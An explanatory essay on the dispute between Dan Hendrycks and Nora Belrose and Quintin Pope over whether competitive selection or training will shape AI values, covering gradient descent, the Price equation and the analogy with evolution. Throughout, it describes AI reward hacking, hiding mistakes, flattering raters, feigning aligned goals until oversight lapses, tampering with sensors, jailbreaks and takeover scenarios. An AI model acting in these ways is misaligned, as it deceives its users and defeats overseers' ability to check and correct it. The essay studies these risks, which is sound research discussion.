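# Why Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the argument that natural selection will make AI dangerous

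## The selection argument and the two researchers who reject it

Natural selection changes a population when some inherited variants leave more copies than others, without anyone choosing the result. In March 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the same process will shape artificial intelligence. He expects companies and armies to copy whichever AI systems help them beat their rivals, and he expects those systems to be selfish, deceptive and power-seeking. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two machine-learning researchers, reject this selection argument. They hold that developers shape AIs directly through training, which has far more influence than competition among finished systems. Who is right matters for judging how likely people are to lose control of AI and whether the remedy is better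 training or less competition.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both hold, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. This could happen without a malicious developer or a laboratory mistake. Some developers may well build altruistic AIs, but others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

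"Selfish" has a technical meaning here. A selfish AI behaves in ways that spread its own information, such as its code or design, at the expense of others, whatever it intends. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, and the genes behind the killing spread without any lion planning it. By the same standard, Hendrycks counts an AI as selfish if it automates a job and leaves a person out of work, even if it doesn't know what a person is. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. This definition is so broad that it would also cover a spreadsheet program that displaced clerks. The prediction that AIs will be selfish is therefore easy to fulfil, but the more alarming prediction, that they will deceive people and seek power,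 needs separate support.

To show that natural selection applies to AIs, Hendrycks uses three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones (inheritance, which the paper calls "retention"), and some variants must spread faster than others.

Hendrycks thinks AIs will meet all three conditions. They will vary because armies, corporations and private users want different things and will adapt AIs accordingly. Hendrycks thinks this variety is more likely than a single all-powerful system appearing overnight. AIs will easily inherit traits because developers can copy or modify older versions, and even when they train a new one from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. AIs will also be unequally successful, since some products sell and others vanish. Hendrycks gives the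 example of web browsers. Users left Internet Explorer for better products such as Chrome, and Microsoft eventually built its replacement, Edge, on the technology that underlies Chrome.

These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks lists car designs, legal systems and musical genres among the things that satisfy them. Meeting them shows that some selection takes place, but not how strong it is or which traits it spreads. Hendrycks concedes that they don't settle how strong selection is, and calls this the one question left open. He says the pressure will be high if AIs adapt quickly, if many different ones exist, or if economic or military rivalry is intense. Speed matters because evolution depends on the number of generations, not years, and a generation of AIs might last minutes.

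Hendrycks uses a story he labels hypothetical to show how competition could lead to deception. Companies give AIs goals such as planning a marketing campaign, along with side-constraints such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company writes "don't get caught breaking the law" instead. Its AI may hardly ever break the law, but it can do so when that would help and go undetected, which gives it an advantage over its rivals. After a year without having to correct an AI, managers start to see checking its work as a waste, so they give it vaguer tasks, then bank accounts, then the power to hire and fire. Companies that delegate less lose business to their competitors.

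Armies face a harsher version of the same choice. Hendrycks imagines commanders who believe that giving AIs more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons, but that refusing while the enemy goes ahead means certain defeat. They might rationally accept the 10% risk.

Under such conditions, usefulness would certainly spread, but an AI that only appears useful can also win customers. Hendrycks notes that human raters reward what they believe to be true, so an AI can score well by telling them what they expect to hear. An AI built into a firm's daily operations is harder to switch off, and therefore more likely to stay in use, whether or not it "wants" to survive. Influence and resources help an AI do its job, so an AI that has them is adopted more widely.

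Hendrycks's historical evidence supports only part of this argument. He points to a trend in which developers gained performance at each step but lost some understanding of how their systems worked. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. Large language models picked up arithmetic and some coding from text without anyone building those skills in. This trend supports the claim that competition can reduce safety, but not the claim that it makes AI systems deceptive.

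Evolution also produced cooperation, in vampire bats that share blood as well as in people, but Hendrycks argues that most of the mechanisms behind it would leave humans out. Organisms return favours to those who can repay them, and humans would soon have little to offer a far more capable AI. Organisms also help their kin, but AIs resemble one another more than they resemble us. Groups of cooperators beat other groups, but a group of AIs might do better without human members. Hendrycks also considers whether a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover morality by reasoning. He replies that this would help only if there are moral truths to discover, those truths are good for humans, and the AI acts on them.

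Hendrycks proposes combining several imperfect safeguards. He says developers should design training objectives with care, perhaps by having an AI simulate a parliament of moral theories that bargain and vote. They could also add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and build tools that inspect a network for signs of deception. He also proposes a coalition of AIs that restrains any member trying to seize power, and regulation modelled on aviation safety. The paper's closing advice includes denying AIs legal rights for several decades, so that people remain free to alter and delete them, and cooperation among companies and nations to "extinguish competitive pressures". This last proposal follows most directly from the argument, because selection would be weak without competition.

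### How developers shape an AI

Pope and Belrose's objection depends on how AI is trained. A modern AI is a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by gradient descent, a method that computes how each weight affects the network's error and then adjusts all the weights to reduce that error.

To see one step of training, suppose a network has a single weight, 2, by which it multiplies its input. For the input 3 it outputs 6, but the right answer is 9. It misses by 3, and squaring the miss gives an error of 9. The gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes, is −18, so raising the weight lowers the error. The training program moves the weight by a small fraction of that amount, say a hundredth, from 2 to 2.18. The output rises to 6.54 and the error drops to about 6.05. The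 program then repeats the step with another example. In a large language model, the error measures how badly the network predicted the next word of a text, and the program adjusts each of the network's billions of weights by its own amount.

Training a model only to predict text does not make it a helpful assistant, so developers then train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then adjusts the language model's weights to make it more likely to give answers that the second network scores highly. The aim is alignment, meaning an AI that has the goals and values its developers or users intend.

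Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the designers wanted the measure to capture. Hendrycks cites an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It ran up a high score by circling the same three targets endlessly, while crashing into other boats, catching fire and never finishing the course. Hendrycks adds that punishing deception removes only the deception that someone detects. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that recognised when a car was undergoing an emissions test.

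People also shape AIs by choosing which ones to train further, buy, keep or delete, much as a breeder chooses which animals will have young. Hendrycks doesn't think this human selection counteracts natural selection, and in an appendix he declines to draw a firm line between the two. A manager who must keep up with competitors picks the AI that keeps the firm competitive, rather than the safest one. On his view, nearly all industrial AI development is already natural selection carried out by people.

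Treating every choice people make under competition as natural selection has some merit, since many purchasing decisions can add up to an outcome that no purchaser wanted. But it also makes the argument harder to test, because the fact that people are choosing can then never count as evidence against it. It seems better to distinguish human choice from natural selection and ask what people reward when they choose.

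### Pope and Belrose

Pope was a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University in February 2024, when the university published the profile *The conscience of AI*. Pope had studied physics and applied mathematics at the University of Rochester and turned to AI around 2019, worried that "the default path" would end badly. Early research on language models reduced the worry. One project examined how tiny changes to a film review could flip a model's classification of it from positive to negative. In September 2023, Pope won a $50,000 first prize in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, for an essay arguing against the "sharp left turn", a predicted sudden jump in an AI's abilities during which its alignment fails. At the time, Belrose worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, at the non-profit research group EleutherAI.

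In late 2023 the two launched a website, AI Optimism, with an essay called "AI is easy to control". By "optimism" they mean mainly a belief that alignment is easy, together with a few ethical and political values. The essay's best-known number is 1%, which readers have reported in two ways. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, first gives it as the risk of human extinction from future AI and later as the chance that a catastrophic AI takeover ever happens. The essay mentions both together as possible results of people losing control of AI. Takeover is the safer reading, since it covers extinction as well as a future in which people survive without power. The figure excludes disasters that people cause by deliberately misusing AI.

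Pope has given two other figures. In March 2023, replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, Pope put the risk at about 5%. By February 2024, Pope's estimate for what Oregon State University calls "pure AI doom" was below 1%. The wording changes each time, so the three figures may not measure the same thing. They also date from 2023 and early 2024, when AI systems were much weaker than they are now. Many leading researchers give far higher odds of catastrophe, 10% or 20% and sometimes well above that, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

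Pope still worries about AI despite his low figure. The Oregon State University profile lists his concerns about the concentration of AI in a few hands, more effective censorship, and a "values lock-in" that would halt social progress. In each case, the danger comes from people who control AI effectively.

### What would decide the question

Does selection among AIs determine what AIs want, or does deliberate shaping by people? Put that way, the question invites the answer "both". A piece of mathematics that Hendrycks invokes, the Price equation, helps to make it sharper. In its standard form it reads:

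$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is the amount of some trait in each AI, $w$ is the number of successors that the AI leaves, and a bar marks an average. The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance term measures selection and is positive when AIs with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term measures transmission, which is how successors differ from the AI they came from, including any differences due to retraining.

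Suppose that 20 of 100 AI assistants hide their mistakes, and that customers order 1.5 times as many copies of these assistants as of the honest ones because their records look clean. Selection alone raises the share of hiders from 20% to about 27% in one generation. Now suppose that developers retrain every copy before shipping it, and that this stops half of the hiders from hiding mistakes. The share instead falls to about 14%, although customers prefer the hiders as strongly as before. All three of Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, but the trait becomes less common when developers retrain the copies.

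Hendrycks comes close to acknowledging this in his appendix. He gives a stricter version of the conditions, from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which requires that variation persist "without developmental bias", that is, without a systematic push on the trait from one generation to the next. Retraining is such a push, so once developers retrain each generation, we can no longer tell from the conditions alone which way the population will change.

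That doesn't settle the matter in favour of Pope and Belrose. Their argument requires training to be powerful, and it also requires developers to aim training at the right target. Developers may be unable to find the hiders, in which case the cure rate is closer to zero than to a half. They may also not want to find them. A company that trains its assistant on customer satisfaction could be teaching it to hide mistakes, and then transmission pushes in the same direction as selection. Byrnes makes a related objection to the 1% figure. He argues that even if an easy technical method for controlling AI exists, some people won't use it, whether from ambition, carelessness or principle.

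## Theoretical arguments that training outweighs selection

Pope answered Hendrycks in September 2023, before writing the joint essay with Belrose, and argued that Hendrycks vastly overestimates the power of evolution. Pope describes selection among AIs as a kind of random search that makes many slightly different copies of a model, scores each one, keeps the best and repeats. Step for step, this is much weaker than gradient descent, which doesn't rely on random changes happening to improve the model.

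### How weak is random search?

A rough calculation gives a sense of the gap. Take a network with a billion weights, and consider changes so small that the error falls in proportion to how far the weights move downhill (the loss is "locally linear"). Let a gradient step and each random copy move the weights the same total distance. The gradient step goes straight downhill. A random copy goes off in a random direction, and in a space with a billion dimensions nearly every direction is almost level. Its gain, as a fraction of the gradient step's, averages zero, with a standard deviation of one over the square root of the number of weights. The best of 1,000 copies lands about 3.24 standard deviations above the average:

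$$\frac{3.24}{\sqrt{10^9}} \approx 0.0001$$

The winner therefore gains about a ten-thousandth as much as one gradient step does. Selection would need nearly 10,000 rounds, or ten million copies in total, to match a single step. Larger populations hardly help, because the best of a million copies is only 4.86 standard deviations above the average.

Pope is right that random search over a network's weights is much less efficient than gradient descent. But buyers choose among models that gradient descent has already shaped, and these differ in a few large ways, such as how cautious an assistant is or how much it does without asking. The disadvantage of random search is smaller when fewer things vary. With 100 adjustable features instead of a billion weights, the best of 1,000 random variants would capture about a third of the gain of a gradient step.

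### Design choices and data

Pope acknowledges that selection can favour certain network designs, training procedures and loss functions (formulas for the error that training reduces), as well as certain weights. But he argues that most of these design choices don't favour particular values. Neither the transformer, the design behind today's language models, nor the older LSTM seems more inclined than the other to copy itself, and doubling the size of the training steps would make little difference to this.

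Training data is less neutral, since it could in principle push a model towards copying itself. But people can inspect data more easily than weights, and researchers have tools for tracing a harmful behaviour to the examples that contributed most to it. Developers also choose their data deliberately. Pope compares forecasting AI development from evolutionary incentives to forecasting an aircraft carrier's course from the breeze. He guesses that between "exactly zero" and "a minuscule amount" of the pressure that has shaped OpenAI's datasets came from how successfully AIs trained on different versions of the data replicated.

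This reply is incomplete because Pope lists loss functions among the things selection can act on, but then addresses only network designs, training settings and data. The loss function affects a model's values more than most of those other choices do. A company that rewards its model for keeping customers chatting will get a different model from one that rewards correct answers, even if both start from the same network and the same text.

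The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes a position close to Pope's. In *What Does AI Want?*, he quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures—not whole systems facing survival pressures". Boudry adds that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it succeeds. That seems too strong. If customers renew their subscriptions to a model that flatters them, and its developer uses their ratings to train the next version, flattery affects what gets copied.

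Pope also expects a few rich organisations to lead AI development, since models improve with size, data and computing power. Selection would then have fewer variants to act on than Hendrycks imagines, though this wouldn't make competition among those organisations any less intense.

### The case that training produces compliance

Pope and Belrose's essay "AI is easy to control" argues that training can get AIs to do what people want. In passages quoted in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the essay compares training an AI with raising a child. Parents can't adjust a child's brain directly, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and most people still grow up reasonably kind. Developers, by contrast, can calculate how to change each connection in an AI to make a desired behaviour more likely. Pope and Belrose call this white-box optimization, and it requires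 access to a system's internals but not an understanding of them. They also write that "we are the innate reward system" for AIs, meaning that developers choose what to reward, whereas evolution gave children their innate drives.

Developers can also experiment in ways that parents can't. They can test an AI in many simulated situations and reset its memory after each one, so that it never adapts to the testers.

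Byrnes thinks people should stop arguing about the phrase "white box". He agrees that developers can view and adjust every weight in a language model, but says it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why the model answers "apple" rather than "banana". Pope and Belrose's argument relies only on developers being able to adjust the weights. That is enough to correct behaviour that someone has seen and scored, but it helps less with behaviour that nobody has seen.

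### Would training remove a hidden plan?

Pope and Belrose apply their argument even to an AI that is secretly planning to kill its user. They argue that the circuits behind the plan take up room in the network, and that gradient descent can dismantle and reuse them to improve performance, so the plan should fade as training goes on. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher who disagrees with much of their essay, accepts in the comments on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that gradient-based training probably makes it harder than evolution does for a system to keep thoughts that don't help it earn reward.

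The argument assumes that the plan makes a difference during training. Suppose a small network computes

$$y = wx + vt$$

where $x$ is the ordinary input and $t$ is a signal that equals 1 only when nobody is checking. If $t$ is 0 in every training example, the second term contributes nothing to the output. The gradient for $v$ is then exactly zero, and training on the error alone will never change it. Real networks offer a dormant circuit less protection. Their weights usually serve several purposes at once, so training on one task disturbs others, and many developers also shrink all weights slightly at every step. Gradient descent may therefore wear a dormant plan away, but nothing guarantees that it will.

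A plan could also survive training by helping the AI score well. Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, argues that a smart AI with almost any goal could work out that it needs a high score in training. Gradient descent would then make the AI better at scoring well without changing its goal, because changing the goal wouldn't raise the score.

Pope had already responded to this kind of argument. Pope thinks networks tend to learn the shortest circuits that solve a problem. A circuit that takes up all of a network's layers can fit in only one way, while one half as long can fit in many, so training is more likely to find the shorter one. An AI that consults a secret goal, concludes that it should behave well and then answers would need a longer circuit than one that simply answers.

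This is a reason to expect less scheming, though probably a weaker one now than in 2023. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can spread a long chain of steps over many passes through the network, so its depth limits them less. Marks doesn't think anyone understands the inductive biases of neural networks well enough to treat such arguments as strong evidence.

### AIs unlike today's language models

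Byrnes's broadest objection is that the essay treats the properties of current language models as evidence about all future AI. He expects the most powerful systems to resemble brains instead, and to keep changing their own weights as they think and work. Choosing such a system's inputs would give people less control over it, because it could learn just by thinking, as a person can work out something new about string theory while lying in bed. Experimental results would also go out of date, because the system would keep learning after it was tested. And people can keep a desire secret for years without their brains erasing it, which suggests that not every kind of learning removes hidden plans.

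Belrose, speaking only for herself, says the argument holds for nearly any AI that developers align with white-box optimization, including brain-like AI, and flatly denies that it depends on language models. Developers can let a system keep learning during their experiments and watch what happens. They can also cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in plain language or restore an earlier version. Belrose asks why anyone would expect the human reward system to overwrite all secret desires.

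Her reply is effective against the claim that experiments become useless, but less effective against the concern about slow change after release. In the same discussion, Byrnes compares future AIs to a start-up founder, who has to keep learning new things, and says the relevant test is whether values can change over years. If AIs do learn on the job, the firms that employ them will do much of the training, and those firms are under the competitive pressure that Hendrycks describes. Belrose's tools would still exist, but the people using them might have different goals from the original developer.

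### Training towards what looks good

Marks accepts that an AI can learn human values easily, but shares Hendrycks's worry that human raters reward whatever looks right to them. A capable enough AI might learn to slip in subtle errors that earn too high a score, or to tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on. If the reward favours looking good over being good, training will push against a network's natural tendency towards simple or honest solutions, so that tendency won't help for long.

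Marks also describes a harder case, in which the raters make no mistakes. An AI knows that people press a thumbs-up button when they are happy with it, and in training the two always go together. The AI could come to value either one, because the data don't distinguish them and both are about equally simple to an AI that understands the world well. The difference shows only when the AI finds a way to get the button pressed without making anyone happy. Marks expects such problems to appear suddenly as models grow, since training can't reward tricking an overseer until a model is clever enough to succeed.

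This objection is a stronger challenge to Pope and Belrose's case than the claim that AIs are hard to shape, because it applies even if gradient descent is powerful. A more powerful method fits the model more closely to the reward, including any errors in the reward. In 2023, Pope was very confident on this point and thought that even simple methods such as RLHF would most likely work on AIs with superhuman abilities. But that prediction depends on whether raters, or AIs helping them, can tell good work from work that only looks good.

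Marks and Pope also disagree about "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. Pope and Belrose count them as a method of control, since a person is steering the model. Marks replies that if a developer wanted a model never to produce racist text, whatever the prompt, and a user can get it to do so with a little effort, the developer has failed. Both descriptions are accurate. A jailbroken model is obeying someone, which counts against the idea that an AI is pursuing its own goals, but it also shows that training didn't instil the behaviour the developer wanted.

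### From one generation to the next

Pope and Belrose extend their case to superhuman AI by arguing that people can control today's AIs, that those AIs can help control slightly better ones, and that this "can continue indefinitely". Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in the same thread as Marks that this works only if each generation gives the next the right or nearly right goals.

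Developers might achieve something weaker by using monitoring and audits to prevent a new generation of AI from causing a catastrophe while still getting useful work out of it. Greenblatt describes a case in which this success doesn't carry over to later generations. Suppose every AI smarter than a human only pretends to share human goals, and stops pretending once its tasks become too hard for people to check. Even if safeguards worked at every earlier stage, nobody could trust the AIs that are supposed to oversee the next ones.

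Even a strong form of control has to be very reliable if people use it repeatedly. If each handover succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, ten in a row succeed about 90% of the time. Keeping the total risk to 1% over ten generations requires each handover to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

Greenblatt thought AIs of roughly human ability could speed up safety research enormously, and was somewhat optimistic that this would be enough if developers could also delay for one to three years at a critical point. But the research needed might equal the work of 300 of the best researchers over 500 years. Even for AIs with human abilities, run fast and in huge numbers, Greenblatt put the risk of catastrophe on the default path at something like 15%. Marks said this chain of handovers was probably the biggest point of disagreement with Pope and Belrose, and asked them for an argument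 that went beyond trusting developers to fix problems as they arise. Belrose's reply in the thread answered Byrnes and didn't address Marks's request.

### When competition chooses the target

The calculation about random search compared selection and gradient descent as ways of doing the same job. They can also do different jobs. Suppose a new kind of assistant has 1% of the market, and each round of purchases raises its odds, the ratio of its share to everyone else's, by 10%. The odds start at 1 to 99, and the newcomer passes half the market once

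$$1.1^n > 99, \quad \text{or} \quad n > \frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.1} \approx 48.2$$

That takes 49 rounds, or about four years if a round lasts a month. Selection this weak could never find a billion good weights. But suppose the newcomer differs only in that its developer rewards it for satisfying customers at the end of each conversation, while rival developers reward answers that experts have checked. Even weak selection then matters a great deal, because the market determines which target most models have, and gradient descent fits every model closely to its developer's target.

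Retraining could stop the spread, as it could with the assistants that hid their mistakes. While the newcomer is rare, correcting one in eleven of its copies each round is enough, since 1.1 × 10/11 = 1. But a company whose sales are growing by 10% a round may not see anything that needs correcting.

Byrnes doubts that everyone would use a method of controlling AI, even an easy one. He expects some developers to build an AI that badly wants something because they want it themselves, such as better solar cells, victory in a war or a famous result. He expects others to do so out of curiosity or because they think it wrong to make only servile AIs. The world would then contain both supervised and runaway AIs, and the outcome would depend on whether attack or defence is easier.

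Belrose set this aside as misuse, which the 1% estimate excludes. She also pointed out that good people have kept dangerous ones more or less in check for millennia, and took this as strong evidence that good AIs could do the same to rogue ones. Byrnes would call it an accident, not misuse, when a careless developer loses control of an AI, and an estimate of takeover risk should include accidents. Belrose's historical examples also come from contests among people of similar ability, so they are weak evidence about a world in which the best AIs are far ahead of everyone else.

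In April 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen questioned how often buyers would favour a dangerous AI. He reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and asked for a formal model to support it, of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics. Cowen wanted the model to reflect that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, and that most people don't look for ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to include principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's rewards to results its employer can observe. Such contracts might get ideal work out of AIs that are indifferent to risk. AIs that dislike risk will shirk somewhat, and if they shirk altogether, people may stop investing in them.

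Cowen is right that the conclusion depends on what buyers want, and that Hendrycks mostly argues from stories. Quillette's *Why AI is not about to go feral* (2026) argues more generally that selection alone doesn't make AIs selfish or dangerous, and that the outcome depends on the pressures and who controls them. But neither buyers' choices nor contracts guarantee safety. In the market example, people do reproduce the AIs that please them, which fills the market with AIs trained to please. Contracts have the weakness that Marks found in human ratings, since an employer can only pay for results that someone can observe.

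Philosophers have since had a similar argument. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne considered the hope that powerful AIs might be indifferent to humanity, and replied that there would be strong selection pressure to design AIs that are not indifferent, because developers want systems they can use. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, finds this reasonable but denies that it shows any danger, because an AI can take an interest in people without destroying them. Svarc also expects much stronger incentives against building an AI that wants to destroy people than against building an indifferent one.

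*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) answers Svarc on three other points but not on this one. Svarc has the stronger case here, since almost nobody would knowingly buy an AI that wanted to kill them. But buyers can reject only the dangers they can detect, and a firm that gains from a risky AI bears only part of the harm if it goes wrong.

In the same reply, Cappelen and colleagues suggest that human selection could give AIs a motive for conflict. AIs might live in conditions where people constantly destroy them and replace them with better models, and where they fail to achieve most of their goals. A desire for power or self-preservation would then be more likely to end in catastrophe. But the ability to replace AIs at will is one reason they are easier to control than people, and Hendrycks also wants people to keep that ability. It becomes dangerous only if training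 has already produced an AI with lasting goals of its own, and Pope and Belrose think gradient descent will prevent that.

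## What evolution and animal breeding show about AI training

Evolution also serves as a precedent for AI training, in an argument that doesn't require AIs to compete. Natural selection has always favoured the humans who left the most descendants, yet many humans use contraception. If so much optimization for one thing produced minds that want other things, gradient descent might also produce AIs that want something other than what they were trained for.

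Natural selection favours what biologists call inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of a person's genes that reach the next generation through their own children or those of relatives. Hardly anyone wants this for its own sake. People inherited desires, such as those for sex and sweet food, that used to lead to it. Once contraception became available, many people used it to have sex without pregnancy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the comparison between human evolution and AI training central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect an AI rewarded for being helpful to end up wanting something that merely went along with helpfulness in training.

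The same history supports the prediction of a sharp left turn. Human brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years, yet in that time people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons and drifted away from maximizing the number of their descendants.

### A leap with an unusual cause

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the essay that won the $50,000 prize, attributes the human leap to a peculiarity of evolution. In most species, what a generation learns dies with it. The next generation inherits only genes, in a mix slightly changed by which individuals bred. This is two-level optimization, in which a slow outer process (evolution) shapes a fast inner learner (the brain) and discards every inner learner after a single outer step. Humans got around this through culture, which passes some of one generation's learning to the next.

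Pope estimates how much this mattered by supposing that a brain makes two small updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds:

$$2 \times 6.3 \times 10^8 \approx 1.26 \times 10^9$$

That is more than 1.2 billion updates per person, while the genes get one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning survives in the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. The calculation treats one brain update as equal to one round of natural selection, which Pope considers conservative because brains probably learn more from each step. On this account, the leap happened because people stopped losing nearly everything they learned, and it didn't require brains to improve suddenly.

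AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, instead of millions of short runs whose results they delete. Pope doubted that OpenAI had used as much computing in total to tune GPT-4's design and training as it used for the final run. Researchers have tried two-level training, but in one well-known method the inner learner used only 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer process, and later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner learner's computing.

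To reproduce the leap in human capabilities, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose training signal leaves out human goals, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer training process, and let it run unsupervised. Pope compares this to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers don't need to study that company's crash records to make their own cars safer.

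Pope also answers the point about contraception by arguing that each person's brain learns from birth, so ancient and modern humans are separate training runs on different data. It isn't surprising, then, that they turned out differently. The usual comparison treats our ancestors' environment as training and the modern world as deployment, as if one system had learned in the first and misbehaved in the second. If anything, Pope thinks, people should compare AI training with how one person learns values over a lifetime.

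AI could still progress very fast. Pope thinks this could happen through AIs doing AI research or seeking out their own training data, but he expects either to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to test in advance. He listed eight alignment techniques, including RLHF, and eleven recent technical advances, and he expected none of the 88 pairings to conflict catastrophically. He worries more about AIs that choose their own data, because their values could drift if they train repeatedly on their own output.

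### Can an explained case still be evidence?

Pope concludes that if we understand why humans advanced so quickly, and the cause is absent from AI development, evolution should not inform forecasts about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this misunderstands how evidence works. He argues that if civilization had taken millions of years to develop, with steady gains throughout, and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness, pessimists would surely have had to become more hopeful about AI. What actually happened must therefore count at least a little in favour of pessimism.

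Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the claim that powerful training usually produces unintended goals. If human history had a 90% chance of going as it did when the claim is true, and a 60% chance when it is false, the odds move from 1:1 to 3:2 and the estimate rises to 60%. Pope in effect holds that the two chances are equal, because features peculiar to evolution would have produced the same history either way, so the estimate stays at 50%. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument here, since it is hard to be certain that those features fully explain the history, but the history may still be only weak evidence for the claim.

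Mowshowitz also questions Pope's three conditions. He argues that an inner learner could be dangerous whether or not anyone built it deliberately, and that it would only need to be better than the outer process at the things that matter, not a billion times stronger. Supervision can also fail even where it exists. Natural selection does act on culture, for example by limiting the size of celibate religious communities, but too slowly to keep modern culture aimed at reproduction.

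The objection about separate training runs is also less reassuring than it first seems, because developers constantly start new runs with new data and more capable models. If similar brains come to value such different things in different surroundings, a learner's values depend heavily on the details of its training, as Mowshowitz argues. Developers would have to get those details right each time, though they can at least examine each model before releasing it.

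Mowshowitz thinks AIs doing AI research is very like humans working out how to teach other humans, the process that Pope says caused the leap. Many copies of a human-level AI researcher, running at machine speed, might speed up research by orders of magnitude. Pope's argument that developers waste little computing power doesn't rule this out, because the gain would come from better research.

### Was culture really the missing channel?

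Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks Pope is wrong about the history. Animals pass on a good deal without genes. Parents teach their young, hormones affect offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another monkey do so, which Kulveit takes as evidence that monkeys can learn a lot by imitation. If passing on lifetime learning brings such enormous gains, it is odd that other species did not achieve them.

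By Pope's arithmetic, a species that retained only a millionth of each lifetime's learning would still change more than a thousand times faster through learning than through genetic evolution, so any animal that copies its parents might be expected to make a leap in capability like the human one. A natural reply is that copying alone doesn't accumulate knowledge, since a young monkey may learn what its mother knew and get no further. That seems right, but it changes the explanation, because the crucial step was then improving on inherited knowledge and not just inheriting it.

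Kulveit suggests that culture started a second evolutionary search, in which ideas spread from brain to brain and people discovered such things as fire and trade. He imagines a world where reciting exactly the right 128 bits gives an ancestor a 50% advantage in fitness. People might be able to pass on such a string long before anyone stumbled on it, and progress would be sudden once someone did. Nobody knows whether human history was like this, so Kulveit doesn't think it can be used to rule out sudden jumps in AI. He is equally wary of pessimists who draw firm conclusions from it.

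Byrnes, who also replied to the joint essay, reviewed the dispute in 2025. He thinks open-ended progress requires people to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope's account covers mainly the sharing. A group of mathematicians shut in a building for a month with only pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. They need no new data or proof-checking software, because they can judge for themselves whether an idea makes sense.

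Byrnes argued that the AI models then available couldn't do all this to any great extent, because they didn't permanently revise what they knew when they noticed a mistake. He calls the change to systems that can do it in any field a "sharp left turn", and expects it to take longer than a single training run. AI has since proved long-open conjectures, but mathematics is the field where software can most easily check an answer. Success there is weaker evidence about what AI can do in fields such as military strategy or running a company, where answers can't be checked quickly and with certainty.

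### From a blind process to a designer

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He prefers to compare the genome to the code developers write, and a person's life to the training run. To argue without relying on evolution that an AI may not pursue the goals its designers intended, he imagines a designer who builds the human brain 100,000 years ago, intending people to spread their genes. She gives them hunger, pain and curiosity, tests them in Africa, sees that they do well and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are taking drugs to suppress their hunger and exploring imaginary landscapes from the sofa, and nobody is offering their life savings for the chance to donate sperm, even though that would spread their genes.

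It is debatable whether the designer failed. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich write in *The Selfish Machine?* that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of all mammals by weight, which looks like success by evolution's usual measure. Byrnes replies that the designer might have had any of several aims, but that the way people live now would have surprised her regardless. Developers could be similarly surprised by any AI that keeps learning after it is tested.

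Much of Pope's criticism doesn't apply to the story, since the designer isn't blind and doesn't delete anyone's learning between steps. But she has fewer tools than AI developers, who can inspect a model's internals, correct it while it works, and describe the behaviour they want in far more detail than hunger or lust describes reproduction. People can also have preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do. They can oppose making a super-plague, for example, and an AI could learn that preference before acquiring the ability. Byrnes takes these points seriously. He doubts that supervisors can keep up with an AI that learns on its own, but considers it an open question whether the AI's good motives would survive.

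In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares (2023) compares confidence in today's methods to training squirrels to reproduce and feeling reassured that they haven't invented birth control. No one would expect squirrels to invent it anyway, so the fact that they haven't is little evidence of what cleverer squirrels would do. Soares also imagines an AI that developers train to think like the mathematician John von Neumann. It might use von Neumann's habits of thought to conclude that it isn't human and needn't share human aims.

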